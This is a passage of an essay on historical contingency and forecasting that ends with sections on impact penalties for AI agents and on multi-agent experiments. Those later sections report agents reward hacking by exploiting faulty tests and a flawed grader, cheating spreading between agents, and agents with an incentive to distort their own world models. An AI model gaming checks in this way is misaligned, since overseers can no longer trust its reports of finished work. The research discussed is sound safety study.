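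This may be true, but only if history is described very coarsely. Forty years of Nazi rule would have lasted the whole adult life of many Europeans, and a great many others would not have survived it. Collins even suggests that 500 years after a nuclear war, human societies might be back on the same long-term path. His evidence includes his 1980 forecast that the Soviet empire would collapse within 30 to 50 years. It collapsed after 11, which supports his view, but one success is weak evidence when the window is so wide.

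He also accepts that there may be real bottlenecks, where later developments can't follow until a rare combination of conditions occurs. His example, from another sociologist, Jack Goldstone, is the wind in the English Channel in November 1688, which let William of Orange land with a Dutch army and take the throne from the Catholic James II. Goldstone argues that with a different wind, Parliament would have lost its power, the freedom that encouraged experimenters and entrepreneurs would have disappeared, nobody would have developed the steam engine, and the world would still be living off the land. If Goldstone is right, a sneeze some weeks earlier could have prevented the industrial revolution by changing the wind.

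Collins doubts several of these links. A Catholic king would have faced a Protestant country experienced in resistance, and might have lost his throne later. Networks of scientists existed in much of Europe, and at times in China and the Islamic world, so scientists and entrepreneurs would eventually have come together somewhere else.

The disagreement is about how long "eventually" is. Suppose England had missed its chance, and the right combination had the same probability of arising somewhere in each later century.

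| Chance per century | Chance of an industrial revolution within two centuries | Within five centuries |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 23% |
| 20% | 36% | 67% |
| 50% | 75% | 97% |

Collins would choose one of the lower rows, and Goldstone would choose something near the top row or above it. The historical record can't settle this, because England's success spread and ended everyone else's chance to achieve the same independently. Collins concludes that theories of military and political turning points mostly fail, but that it is too early to say for the economy and culture.

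### Discoveries made twice

Individual inventions offer more cases. "Are Inventions Inevitable?", a 1922 paper by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and four observers reported sunspots in 1611.

Robert Merton took this further in 1961. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 such multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two independent discoverers, 51 had three, and the rest had between four and nine. Merton argued that multiples are the rule in science, and that many discoveries credited to one person would have been multiples if other researchers had not read the news and dropped the subject. He found 32 cases in which other scientists had duplicated the work of the physicist Lord Kelvin. Those cases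 involved 30 other scientists, several of them famous. On this view a genius does alone what would otherwise need many people, so Kelvin's early death would have delayed physics in many places without stopping it in any of them.

Such lists can't include what nobody found. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested estimating how much is missing by imagining 1,000 blindfolded people, each reaching for one of 1,000 apples. On average, about 368 apples are left untouched, 368 get one hand, 184 get two and 61 get three. The last two figures are close to Merton's counts of 179 discoveries made twice and 51 made three times. So the lists that seemed to prove discoveries inevitable also fit the possibility that researchers miss more than a third of what there is to find.

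A slightly more exact estimate assumes that each possible discovery has m finders on average, who arrive at random. The number of discoveries with exactly k finders is then proportional to mᵏ/k!, so the ratio of triples to doubles is m/3. Merton had 51 triples and 179 doubles, a ratio of 0.285, which gives an m of about 0.85. The share of possible discoveries with no finder is e⁻ᵐ, or about 43 per cent. Ogburn and Thomas had 36 triples and 90 doubles, which gives an m of 1.2 and a missed share of 30 per cent.

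The next generation can still make a discovery that this one misses. If every generation misses 43 per cent of what remains, only 8 per cent is left after three generations. But this calculation assumes that all discoveries are equally easy, and they aren't. Easy ones make up most of any list of multiples (discoveries made independently by more than one person), so the true share that people miss is probably larger, and the hardest ideas could wait a very long time.

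Multiples are also less independent than they look. Darwin and Wallace had both read Thomas Malthus on population, and both had travelled widely at a time when British naturalists were collecting species from all over the world. Their case shows that biology could have arrived at natural selection if either man had been missing, but not that it could have done so without Malthus or the voyages. Lists of multiples also depend on what counts as the same invention. A sociologist would count two steamboats with different engines as one multiple, while an engineer would call them separate designs.

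### Relativity and Don Quixote

Scientists tend to reach the same results because they study the same world. By 1905 Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had worked out much of the mathematics of special relativity, and Einstein wrote near the end of his life that the theory had been ripe for discovery. But his collaborator Leopold Infeld recalled him doubting, in the 1930s, that anyone else would yet have found general relativity, the theory of gravity he completed in 1915.

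Even so, the delay would have been limited. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's laws. Clocks on navigation satellites run about 38 microseconds a day faster than clocks on the ground, mostly because gravity is weaker at that height, so engineers in the 1970s would have run into the effect even without a theory.

Novelists have no observations, like those of Mercury, to correct their work. Collins reports that the Russian critic Osip Brik nevertheless claimed that someone would have written *Eugene Onegin* without Pushkin, and *Don Quixote* without Cervantes, because authors mostly recombine the devices they inherit. Collins similarly thinks that the early deaths of philosophers would make no difference to the history of ideas.

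Brik is probably right that somebody in Spain would have made fun of tales of chivalry. But people who love *Don Quixote* love the book rather than the idea of it, and no one else would have written Cervantes's book. Even if a writer faces only one real choice every ten words, between two equally good phrases, a 1,000-word passage has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰.

Many inventions have some features that would have come anyway and others that depended on chance. Several people were trying to build a typewriter in the nineteenth century, so offices would have had one by 1900 in almost any history, but the letters on its keys could easily have been in a different order.

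### Whether slavery had to end

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that the abolition of slavery was much less inevitable than it now seems. Most large civilisations had kept slaves for thousands of years, and few of their thinkers had objected to slavery itself. An organised campaign to end it everywhere arose only once, largely among Quakers in Pennsylvania and Britain in the eighteenth century, and Britain then pressed other countries to follow.

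The sugar colonies were still making money when Britain banned the slave trade in 1807, which is evidence against the usual alternative explanation, that slavery became unprofitable as economies industrialised. When Parliament voted in 1833 to free most slaves in the empire, it paid their owners 20 million pounds, about 40 per cent of the government's annual spending. The Netherlands was also a rich commercial country, but it had only a weak antislavery movement and kept slavery in its Caribbean colonies until 1863. If economic change had caused abolitionism, it should have arisen independently in several countries, just as Newton and Leibniz each developed calculus.

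This argument is serious but has the same weakness as Goldstone's. One successful campaign spread across the world, leaving no untouched country where a second could appear. Enslaved people also fought for their own freedom. A revolt that began in 1791 in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, led France to abolish slavery in 1794. Napoleon failed to restore slavery in Haiti, but he did restore it elsewhere in the French empire in 1802. This supports MacAskill's view that abolition could be reversed.

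Industrialisation may eventually have made slavery harder to defend, but it didn't rule out forced labour. Germany and the Soviet Union put millions of prisoners to work in the twentieth century. The evidence therefore supports a modest version of MacAskill's claim, that abolition could easily have come many decades later. Nobody knows whether it might never have come. Even a 50-year delay would have kept millions of people enslaved for their whole lives.

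If the campaign depended on a few unusual people, a tiny event that changed who was born could have prevented it and so caused such a delay. If it needed only some determined believers among tens of thousands of Quakers, others would probably have come forward.

### What a good forecast proves

Forecasts made long in advance offer a test that doesn't depend on imagining other histories. Suppose that a forecaster gives an event the probability f, and that its actual chance, given everything already in place that day, is q. A standard measure of the forecaster's error is the Brier score, the squared gap between f and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who says 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event occurs and 0.81 if it doesn't. The expected score is

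(f − q)² + q(1 − q).

The expected Brier score is the sum of (p−q)², which reflects the forecaster's ignorance, and q(1−q), which reflects chance, where p is the forecast probability and q is the true one. If a perturbation on the day of the forecast redraws everything still left to chance, it changes the result with probability 2q(1−q), which is at most twice the expected Brier score. A low average score therefore shows that small events rarely change the results, whatever method the forecaster used. A high score doesn't settle the question, because it may come entirely from the forecaster's ignorance.

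Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that many past forecasts were too vague to judge and that few gave probabilities. One of the specific ones, from 1980, put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, up from 4.1 billion in 1975. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was only 3 or 4 per cent too high. By the rough estimate given earlier for conceptions, a sneeze in 1975 would have replaced nearly everybody born after 1976 with someone else. People born after 1976 made up over two fifths of the world's population in 2000, yet the total would hardly have changed.

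The best evidence on politics comes from *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 to forecast which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast which countries' borders would change. Some participants were specialists in the subject.

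Three countries became declared nuclear powers in that time, India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Of the 40 border questions, 9 ended in a change, including the secession of southern Sudan and the conflict between Russia and Ukraine. The table averages the scores over all three periods and compares them with the scores of a forecaster who knew in advance how often such changes would occur and gave that rate as the probability every time.

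| Question and forecasters | Average Brier score | Improvement on always giving the overall rate | Upper limit on the chance of a changed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.034 | 56% | 7% |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 0.057 | 25% | 11% |
| Borders, specialists | 0.097 | 24% | 19% |
| Borders, others | 0.092 | 28% | 18% |

The limit holds for any forecaster, so the lowest figure for each question is the one to use. For nuclear weapons it is about 7 per cent per country. Most countries that might have built a bomb in 1988 or 1997 but didn't would therefore still not have built one if a few million small events, such as sneezes, had gone differently. Across 21 candidates, though, 7 per cent each could add up to one or two countries with a different nuclear status, and one more nuclear power in the wrong place could matter more than everything else on the list.

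These limits are rough. The forecasts cover only a few events, and not all of those were independent, since Pakistan tested its weapons in response to India's tests. Participants could answer only in steps of 0.1, and 65 per cent of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues also chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters what they call a sporting chance. On faster-moving matters, such as changes of leader and economic indicators, specialists in Tetlock's earlier work struggled to beat a simple extrapolation even over a few years. Tetlock and colleagues think it far-fetched that anyone could name the US president 25 years ahead, and the closeness of many elections supports that view.

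They also considered how the scores would have changed if history had gone differently. Colleagues they consulted in 2022 found only one alternative moderately plausible, that Iran had acquired the bomb. The specialists would then have done even better compared with the others. If there had been a nuclear war before 2022, the specialists' advantage would have disappeared. So how well someone appears to forecast depends partly on how events turned out.

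Forecasting errors on borders grew about 2.5 times as fast with time as those on nuclear weapons, and specialists had no advantage on borders. One reason may be that a bomb needs reactors or centrifuges, which take years to build and are known to specialists, while one short war can move a border. If so, borders are more sensitive to small events, but the specialists might equally have been looking at the wrong causes.

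### Why a bad forecast proves much less

Forecasts can fail because tiny changes alter the outcome or because the forecaster lacks the facts, and the failures look the same in both cases. Someone guessing how a coin has landed under a cup is right only about half the time, even though the result is already fixed.

In "Predicting history" (2019), Joseph Risi, Duncan Watts and three co-authors tested whether people can recognise historic events as they happen. They used nearly two million cables that American diplomats sent in the 1970s, a small number of which government historians later chose for the official published record. They trained computer models to identify the chosen cables from their text. The models found some, but they missed many and flagged many others that the historians had passed over.

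Historic cables are hard to identify in advance partly because they are rare. Suppose that one cable in 1,000 is historic, and that a model catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the rest. Out of a million cables it would flag 900 historic ones and 9,990 others, so fewer than one flagged cable in twelve would be historic. A cable can also become important because of later events, as a dull report on the Iranian opposition might after the revolution of 1979. But that revolution had large causes as well as small ones, and historians' choices of which cables matter also reflect their tastes. The study therefore shows that significance is hard to predict, but not that small accidents create it.

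The Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik of the Music Lab experiments led with colleagues, tested how well individual lives can be predicted. It gave 160 research teams data from a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families from the birth of a child. The teams used nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each family, collected between the child's birth and age 9, to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and a parent losing a job. The best predictions, reported in 2020, accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and only about 5 per cent in the other four outcomes. A simple model with four pieces of information did almost as well.

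A 2024 follow-up by Ian Lundberg, Salganik and others suggests that accidents alone don't explain the prediction errors. They interviewed 40 of the families and sorted the reasons for the errors into several kinds. Some important events happened after the last survey, so the data could not include them. Other influences already existed, but the surveys had not asked about them or had measured them badly. The teams also had too few families to train their models on, only about 2,100, and far more variables than that for each family.

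Only the first kind leaves room for a tiny perturbation to matter, and not every event of that kind is small. A recession that closes a factory between the surveys can't be predicted from a child's file, but no change in one family's routine would have stopped it. Chance after age 9 therefore accounts for at most the 80 per cent of variation in grades that the models missed, and nobody knows how much less.

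*Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods for estimating the highest accuracy that any forecast could reach. Better forecasting methods are worth looking for only if the best current forecasts fall far short of that limit. But many of these estimates measure how regular a series of past data is, so they describe the limit for a forecaster who has only that series. Someone with other relevant information could still do better.

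Comparing outcomes avoids the problem, as Music Lab did with its eight worlds. Historians can't rerun events, but they can simulate reruns. Fagan (2021), in *Contemplating contingency*, describes a study that simulated the Battle of Britain, the air war of 1940, by drawing days at random from the record and adding up each day's losses. The number of British pilots differed more and more from run to run as the battle went on, although every simulation used only days that had really happened. Fagan concludes that most flukes don't matter to the course of history but a few do.

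The drift doesn't show how often Britain would have lost. Fagan and his co-authors therefore had to assume a chance of victory in the real battle and work out how it would change if Germany had fought differently. If Germany had attacked earlier and concentrated on airfields, a 50 per cent chance of British victory would have fallen to about 10 per cent, and a 98 per cent chance to about 34 per cent. On the usual account, some German crews got lost one night in August and bombed London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Germany then switched its attacks from airfields to London.

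## What this implies for the small actions of an AI agent

The German crews who bombed London by mistake could not have foreseen what followed. An AI agent that sends messages, books flights or edits files for its user also cannot foresee what will follow from many of its actions. Some researchers want to give such agents a reason to change the world as little as possible. Whether that can work depends on whether unforeseeable consequences count as changes.

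### A cost for side effects

A harmless goal can become dangerous in a powerful system. Arbital's *Low impact*, an online reference article on AI safety, imagines asking an AI to paint every car pink. The fastest way might be to release self-copying microscopic machines that keep multiplying after the cars are painted. The designers could forbid this, but they would have to foresee every other such disaster too. An impact penalty would instead discourage side effects in general, in the hope that "few side effects" is much easier to specify than everything people care about.

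Armstrong and Levinstein write the agent's score as

U = u − μR

Here u is how well the agent does its task, R is how much it changes the world, and μ is the weight on R. Suppose ordinary paint gives u = 0.9 and R = 0.1, the machines give u = 1 and R = 50, and doing nothing gives 0 for both. If μ is 1, ordinary paint scores 0.8 and the machines score −49, so the agent uses paint. If μ is above 9, even paint scores below 0, so the agent does nothing. If μ is below about 0.002, the machines score highest and the agent uses them.

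Designers could start with a high μ and lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the safe range may be so narrow that a single step takes the agent from idle to dangerous. For some tasks there may be no safe range, because the mere news that the AI had done something could change economic policy or the course of AI research.

R also needs a baseline, a world to compare the actual one with. Armstrong and Levinstein use the world in which the AI was never switched on. Naiff and Goel (2023) review the alternatives in *Low-impact agency* and find problems with each. If the baseline is the world as it was when the agent started, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. If it is the world in which the agent stops acting from now on, the baseline for a self-driving car in the middle of a bend would be a crash.

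### An email that changes everything

Arbital's objection is that every act influences everything later, if only by a minute amount. If R is the number of things an act alters, every act has the same R, the largest possible. Subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change which act scores highest, so the agent behaves as if it had no penalty. The penalty might still restrain an agent during training, if the agent's crude picture of the world implied that most of its acts affect very little. Once the agent learned enough physics to see that its acts affect everything, the penalty would stop working, possibly after the agent had become too capable for anyone to shut down.

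Measuring the size of the changes instead of counting them doesn't solve the problem. If any act will eventually move every molecule in the atmosphere, Arbital argues, the agent gets no larger penalty for moving them into a hurricane where it wants one. A blog post, *test cases for impact regularisation methods*, turns this into a test in which an AI has to cool a data centre. It can do so in the ordinary way or by bringing on an ice age, and both choices move the air molecules equally far from where they would have been.

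If an agent sends one ordinary email that moves a meeting from two o'clock to three, the people invited will do many things at slightly different times. By the rough estimates given earlier, that is enough to change the weather and, after that, nearly all births. Naiff and Goel reach the same conclusion about lifting a finger. The effect on the penalty depends on which outcomes R includes.

| Outcome that R includes | Effect of the email |
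|---|---|
| Position of every air molecule | Different everywhere within weeks |
| Which children are born | Nearly all different after just over a year |
| Winner of an evenly balanced election years later | Up to a 50% chance of a different winner |
| Winner of an election with a 99% favourite | Up to a 2% chance of a different winner |
| World population in 25 years | Almost the same |

The objection therefore works only if R includes fine details, such as air molecules or people's identities, or outcomes that chance could easily tip either way. The email barely changes broad totals, so a penalty on those alone would not be at its maximum. But it would miss some deliberate harm. In another test from the same blog post, the AI in charge of the data centre steers hurricanes onto industrial countries, without changing the total number of hurricanes, so that those countries emit less greenhouse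 gas and the centre is easier to keep cool.

### Changed odds instead of changed results

Armstrong and Levinstein reply by comparing probabilities. They describe the world by millions or billions of coarse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. R measures how much switching on the AI changes the probabilities of these variables' values. The email changes a great many outcomes but hardly any of their probabilities, so its R is close to zero.

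Armstrong and Levinstein describe an AI that makes breakfast on election day for a capricious voter. He votes for Alice, partly because he ate apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins. They think this should count as a low impact, since many minor things could have swung an election that close.

An election also shows why a penalty on changed results fails. Suppose the agent can either send the email years beforehand, which at most re-randomizes everything that chance affects, or rig the election.

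| What the agent does | Chance of a different winner if A starts at 50% | Shift in A's odds | Chance of a different winner if A starts at 90% | Shift in A's odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the email | 50% | 0 | 18% | 0 |
| Rigs the election for A | 50% | 50 points | 10% | 10 points |
| Rigs the election for B | 50% | 50 points | 90% | 90 points |

If the penalty depends on whether the result changes, rigging an even election is penalised as much as sending the email, and rigging an election for the favourite is penalised less. If the penalty depends on how much the odds shift, only the rigging is penalised.

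The exact formula for R matters, though. One that Armstrong and Levinstein suggest takes the largest change in the probability of any single combination of all the variables. With 30 independent variables that are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, there are about a billion combinations, each with a probability of about one in a billion. An agent that fixes one variable doubles the probability of half the combinations and makes the rest impossible. No probability changes by more than about one in a billion, so R is practically zero even though the agent fully controls one variable. Half the sum of all the changes is a much better measure, and here it equals 0.5. Armstrong and Levinstein do say that softer versions of their formula could work.

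The blog post of test cases gives a reason to doubt that the choice of breakfast is harmless. In its version, an AI chooses between making apricots, which lead to a vote for Alice, and biscuits, which lead to a vote for Bob. The post objects that an agent free to settle many close calls would have too much influence over the world. This is a strong objection if the agent can foresee the votes. Suppose that 100 decisions are each evenly balanced, and that the agent can raise the chance of the result it prefers from 50 to 60 per cent in each. Its chance of getting that result in more than half of them rises from 46 to 97 per cent. But the penalty should then count the agent's effect on the odds. The breakfast is harmless in Armstrong and Levinstein's version because the voter is unpredictable.

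### Harm that the agent cannot foresee

If only foreseeable changes count, an agent may be allowed to cause harm that it can't predict. Arbital asks whether it would be all right to release poisons as long as the agent doesn't know who will get hurt. Counting changes in broad variables, such as total deaths, mostly solves this problem. If a poison gives each of a million people a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, the agent can't name a single victim, but it can predict about 1,000 deaths, give or take about 60. The poison therefore has a large foreseeable effect on the total, even though it barely changes each person's odds.

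Harm that the agent doesn't foresee at all is a more serious problem. Chemists introduced CFCs around 1930 as a safe refrigerant, and nobody worked out until 1974 that they could damage the ozone layer. A penalty on foreseeable changes would not have discouraged their use. Careful people would have made the same mistake, so this is a limit on foresight in general. But an impact penalty adds a danger by rewarding the agent for ignorance. Naiff and Goel point out that the agent calculates its impact with its own model of the world, so it has an incentive to alter the model until its plans look harmless.

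The opposite worry is that an agent might cause butterfly effects on purpose if it isn't penalized for them. A contributor to the online discussion *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* raises this and suggests limiting how well the agent can predict the effects of its actions, though this would also make it less useful. But an agent can only aim a butterfly effect if it can foresee the result, and then its action shifts the odds in its own forecast, where a penalty can count the change. The agent therefore has to use the same forecasts for planning and for calculating the penalty, because a cruder model could miss effects the agent had planned.

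Chaos also limits how far ahead anyone can steer events. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) discusses the fear that an AI might say something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice, and so set off a planned chain of events that ends in catastrophe. It argues that no intelligence, however great, could predict such a chain. Someone could still partly control the weather, but only by adjusting it day by day as the errors grow. In simulations with an AI weather model, small nudges a few days ahead have moved a hurricane's track away from a city, although such models are a poor guide to how tiny disturbances grow. Steering a storm several days ahead may therefore become possible, but almost certainly nobody will be able to steer one a year ahead by sending a single email.

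A penalty on knowable harm can make current AI agents less harmful. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents could do one another favours, some of which were traps that could harm an absent team. With a penalty on harmful favours, the share of trap favours that did harm fell from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent, but the share of all favours granted also fell, from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent. The researchers then gave the agents automatic reports of errors that their earlier changes had caused elsewhere. These seemed to help the agents keep granting favours in safer ways, which makes sense, since a report lets an agent foresee some harm that it missed before.

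### A million small pushes

A penalty on each agent's own impact can miss the combined effect of many agents. Suppose a million agents each push some total up or down by one unit, for instance by buying or selling one share. If the pushes are independent and equally likely to go either way, they typically move the total by about 1,000 units, the square root of a million. If the agents are copies that all make the same mistake, they move it by a million units.

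Between these extremes, the variance of the total is n + n(n−1)ρ, where n is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' pushes. When n is large, even a small correlation can make the variance much larger than it would be if the pushes were independent.

| Correlation between any two agents | Typical change in the total |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | about 10,000 |
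| 0.01 | about 100,000 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 |

Copies of one model will often respond similarly to similar requests, so the correlation between their responses is unlikely to be tiny. Their common error is a shared shock, like the covert chatbot that moved opinions by one point. Anyone who tests the model beforehand can also learn which way it errs, and so which way the error shifts the odds.

Armstrong and Levinstein accept that several low-impact AIs could together have a large impact, and they propose using this deliberately. To deflect an asteroid with a laser, one AI could calculate the horizontal aim and another the vertical, each acting as if the other were switched off. Neither would expect to change anything, because a laser with only one correct coordinate misses. The same arrangement could cause harm that neither agent's penalty includes. Arbital describes a related problem with two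 AIs that each take over the whole job if the other stops. Each compares acting with not acting, finds that the job gets done either way, and concludes that it has almost no impact.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist, but they call this a patch, not a general solution. For a million copies of one model, it would make more sense to compare a world where every copy has a certain habit with a world where none does. The developer who chooses the model in effect makes that choice for all the copies.

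Interaction can strengthen tendencies that copies of a model share. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), Flint, Aiello and colleagues studied groups of identical language-model agents that had to settle on one of two words. The agents met in random pairs, scored when they chose the same word and remembered their recent meetings. In small groups, early luck often decided the winner. As the groups grew, one word won more often, and above a certain size it won every time. With GPT-4o and one pair of words, that word's share of wins rose from 63 to 100 per cent with group size. The size at which one word always won ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

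A small disturbance can change the result in a small group of these agents, but not in a very large one. With one pair of words, individual agents based on Llama 3.1 leaned towards one word, but groups of six or more leaned towards the other. So testing one agent may not show which word a million agents will choose.

### When agents react to one another

In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how much a superficial change matters when language models play the part of people. Their agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. The researchers described each player's persona in different formats while keeping its strategy the same. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated 98.2 per cent of the time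 with a plain description and 23.0 per cent with a more descriptive one.

Part of this effect came from the interaction between the players. The change of wording moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 percentage points against opponents that followed fixed rules, such as always cooperating, compared with 75 when it played itself. The effect was also larger in self-play for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, by 46 and 29 points, but about 9 points smaller for DeepSeek. One betrayal can provoke another, which may explain the larger effects but not DeepSeek's smaller one.

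Over 30 runs of each version, the new wording moved the averages in a consistent direction. It shifted the odds, much as the Palm Beach ballot did, so it isn't a butterfly effect in Lorenz's sense, despite the paper's title. In a second simulation, of a social network with 100 agents, GPT-5.2's personas were rewritten from bullet points into prose. Agents chose the same kind of action (posting, replying or staying silent) 99.7 per cent of the time, but directed it at the same target only 55 per cent of the time. A researcher who looked only at how often agents replied would have missed the difference.

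Amplification can also lead to lock-in. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, let groups of 50 agents repeatedly choose between two opinions after seeing what all the others thought. They then added agents that never changed their minds, and later removed them. On a question about gender, adding 35 of these agents changed one group's opinion permanently. On renewable energy, a group returned to its original view after 225 of them had been added and removed. Whether a group's opinion could be changed permanently depended on how strongly its model followed the majority and how strongly the model preferred one opinion. Adding 35 agents to a group of 50 is not a tiny perturbation, so this is better evidence for lock-in than for the power of small events.

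Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, planted one agent that always cheated and 64 honest ones in each of 12 networks of 256 agents. Cheating here meant reward hacking, which is passing an automatic check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task. Vaid gave the agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail, and told them not to cheat. Every agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

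That gap probably overstates the influence of neighbours. None of the 3,055 agents working on one of the problems cheated, although their networks had a planted cheater too. They add to the count of honest agents with honest neighbours, but they may have been honest because of the problem rather than their neighbours. Vaid's other experiments are stronger evidence of copying, because he changed only what agents saw of their teammates' work. One accepted cheat in the shared record raised cheating by GPT-4.1 from 9 to 86 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

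It's also doubtful that the planted cheater made much difference. On the problem where cheating spread, 11 per cent of the agents that Vaid hadn't planted, about 21 in each network, cheated in the first round. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, so most of the first cheats arose without it, and cheating would probably have spread anyway. Three rounds later the share had reached 30 per cent, or 12 per cent where the honest agents posted warnings. A warning could affect the broad outcome even though removing one cheater probably would not.

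Cheating can also spread without a researcher planting it. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a Google DeepMind simulation in which 100 agents worked on 71 shared problems. After 57 minutes they had correctly solved 37, and then one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. Within another 27 minutes the exploit had spread through their shared library, and the remaining 34 problems had been marked as solved. If that agent had missed the flaw, another might have found it soon afterwards, but a single run can't show how soon.

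### From agents to human societies

These experiments are direct evidence about networks of AI agents, though from only a few artificial tasks. They are much weaker evidence about people, partly because copies of a model are far more alike than people are. About 16,000 of the 20,000 agents in Vaid's study ran on one model, so a weakness in that model could appear in most of them at once. Thresholds vary much more in a human crowd, which can stop a cascade early or, as in Granovetter's square, let one begin.

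Vaid connects his results to research on people, who also break rules more often after seeing that others have. But he had no human participants, and his agents may have copied for the simpler reason that the faulty test had rejected every correct solution and a teammate's cheat showed them code that passed. Agents are also faster than people. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* notes that they can work for longer and take in large amounts of information instantly. A trick that reaches 100 agents in 27 minutes might take weeks to spread through an office, giving someone time to object.

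The wording of a persona has no close equivalent in human life, since nobody receives their character as a paragraph of instructions. Ye and colleagues say that separate evidence is needed to show whether simulated agents behave like people. Their results show that one model can't represent a society, because someone who simulated people with GPT-5.2 would conclude that interaction magnifies small differences, while someone who used DeepSeek would conclude that it dampens them.
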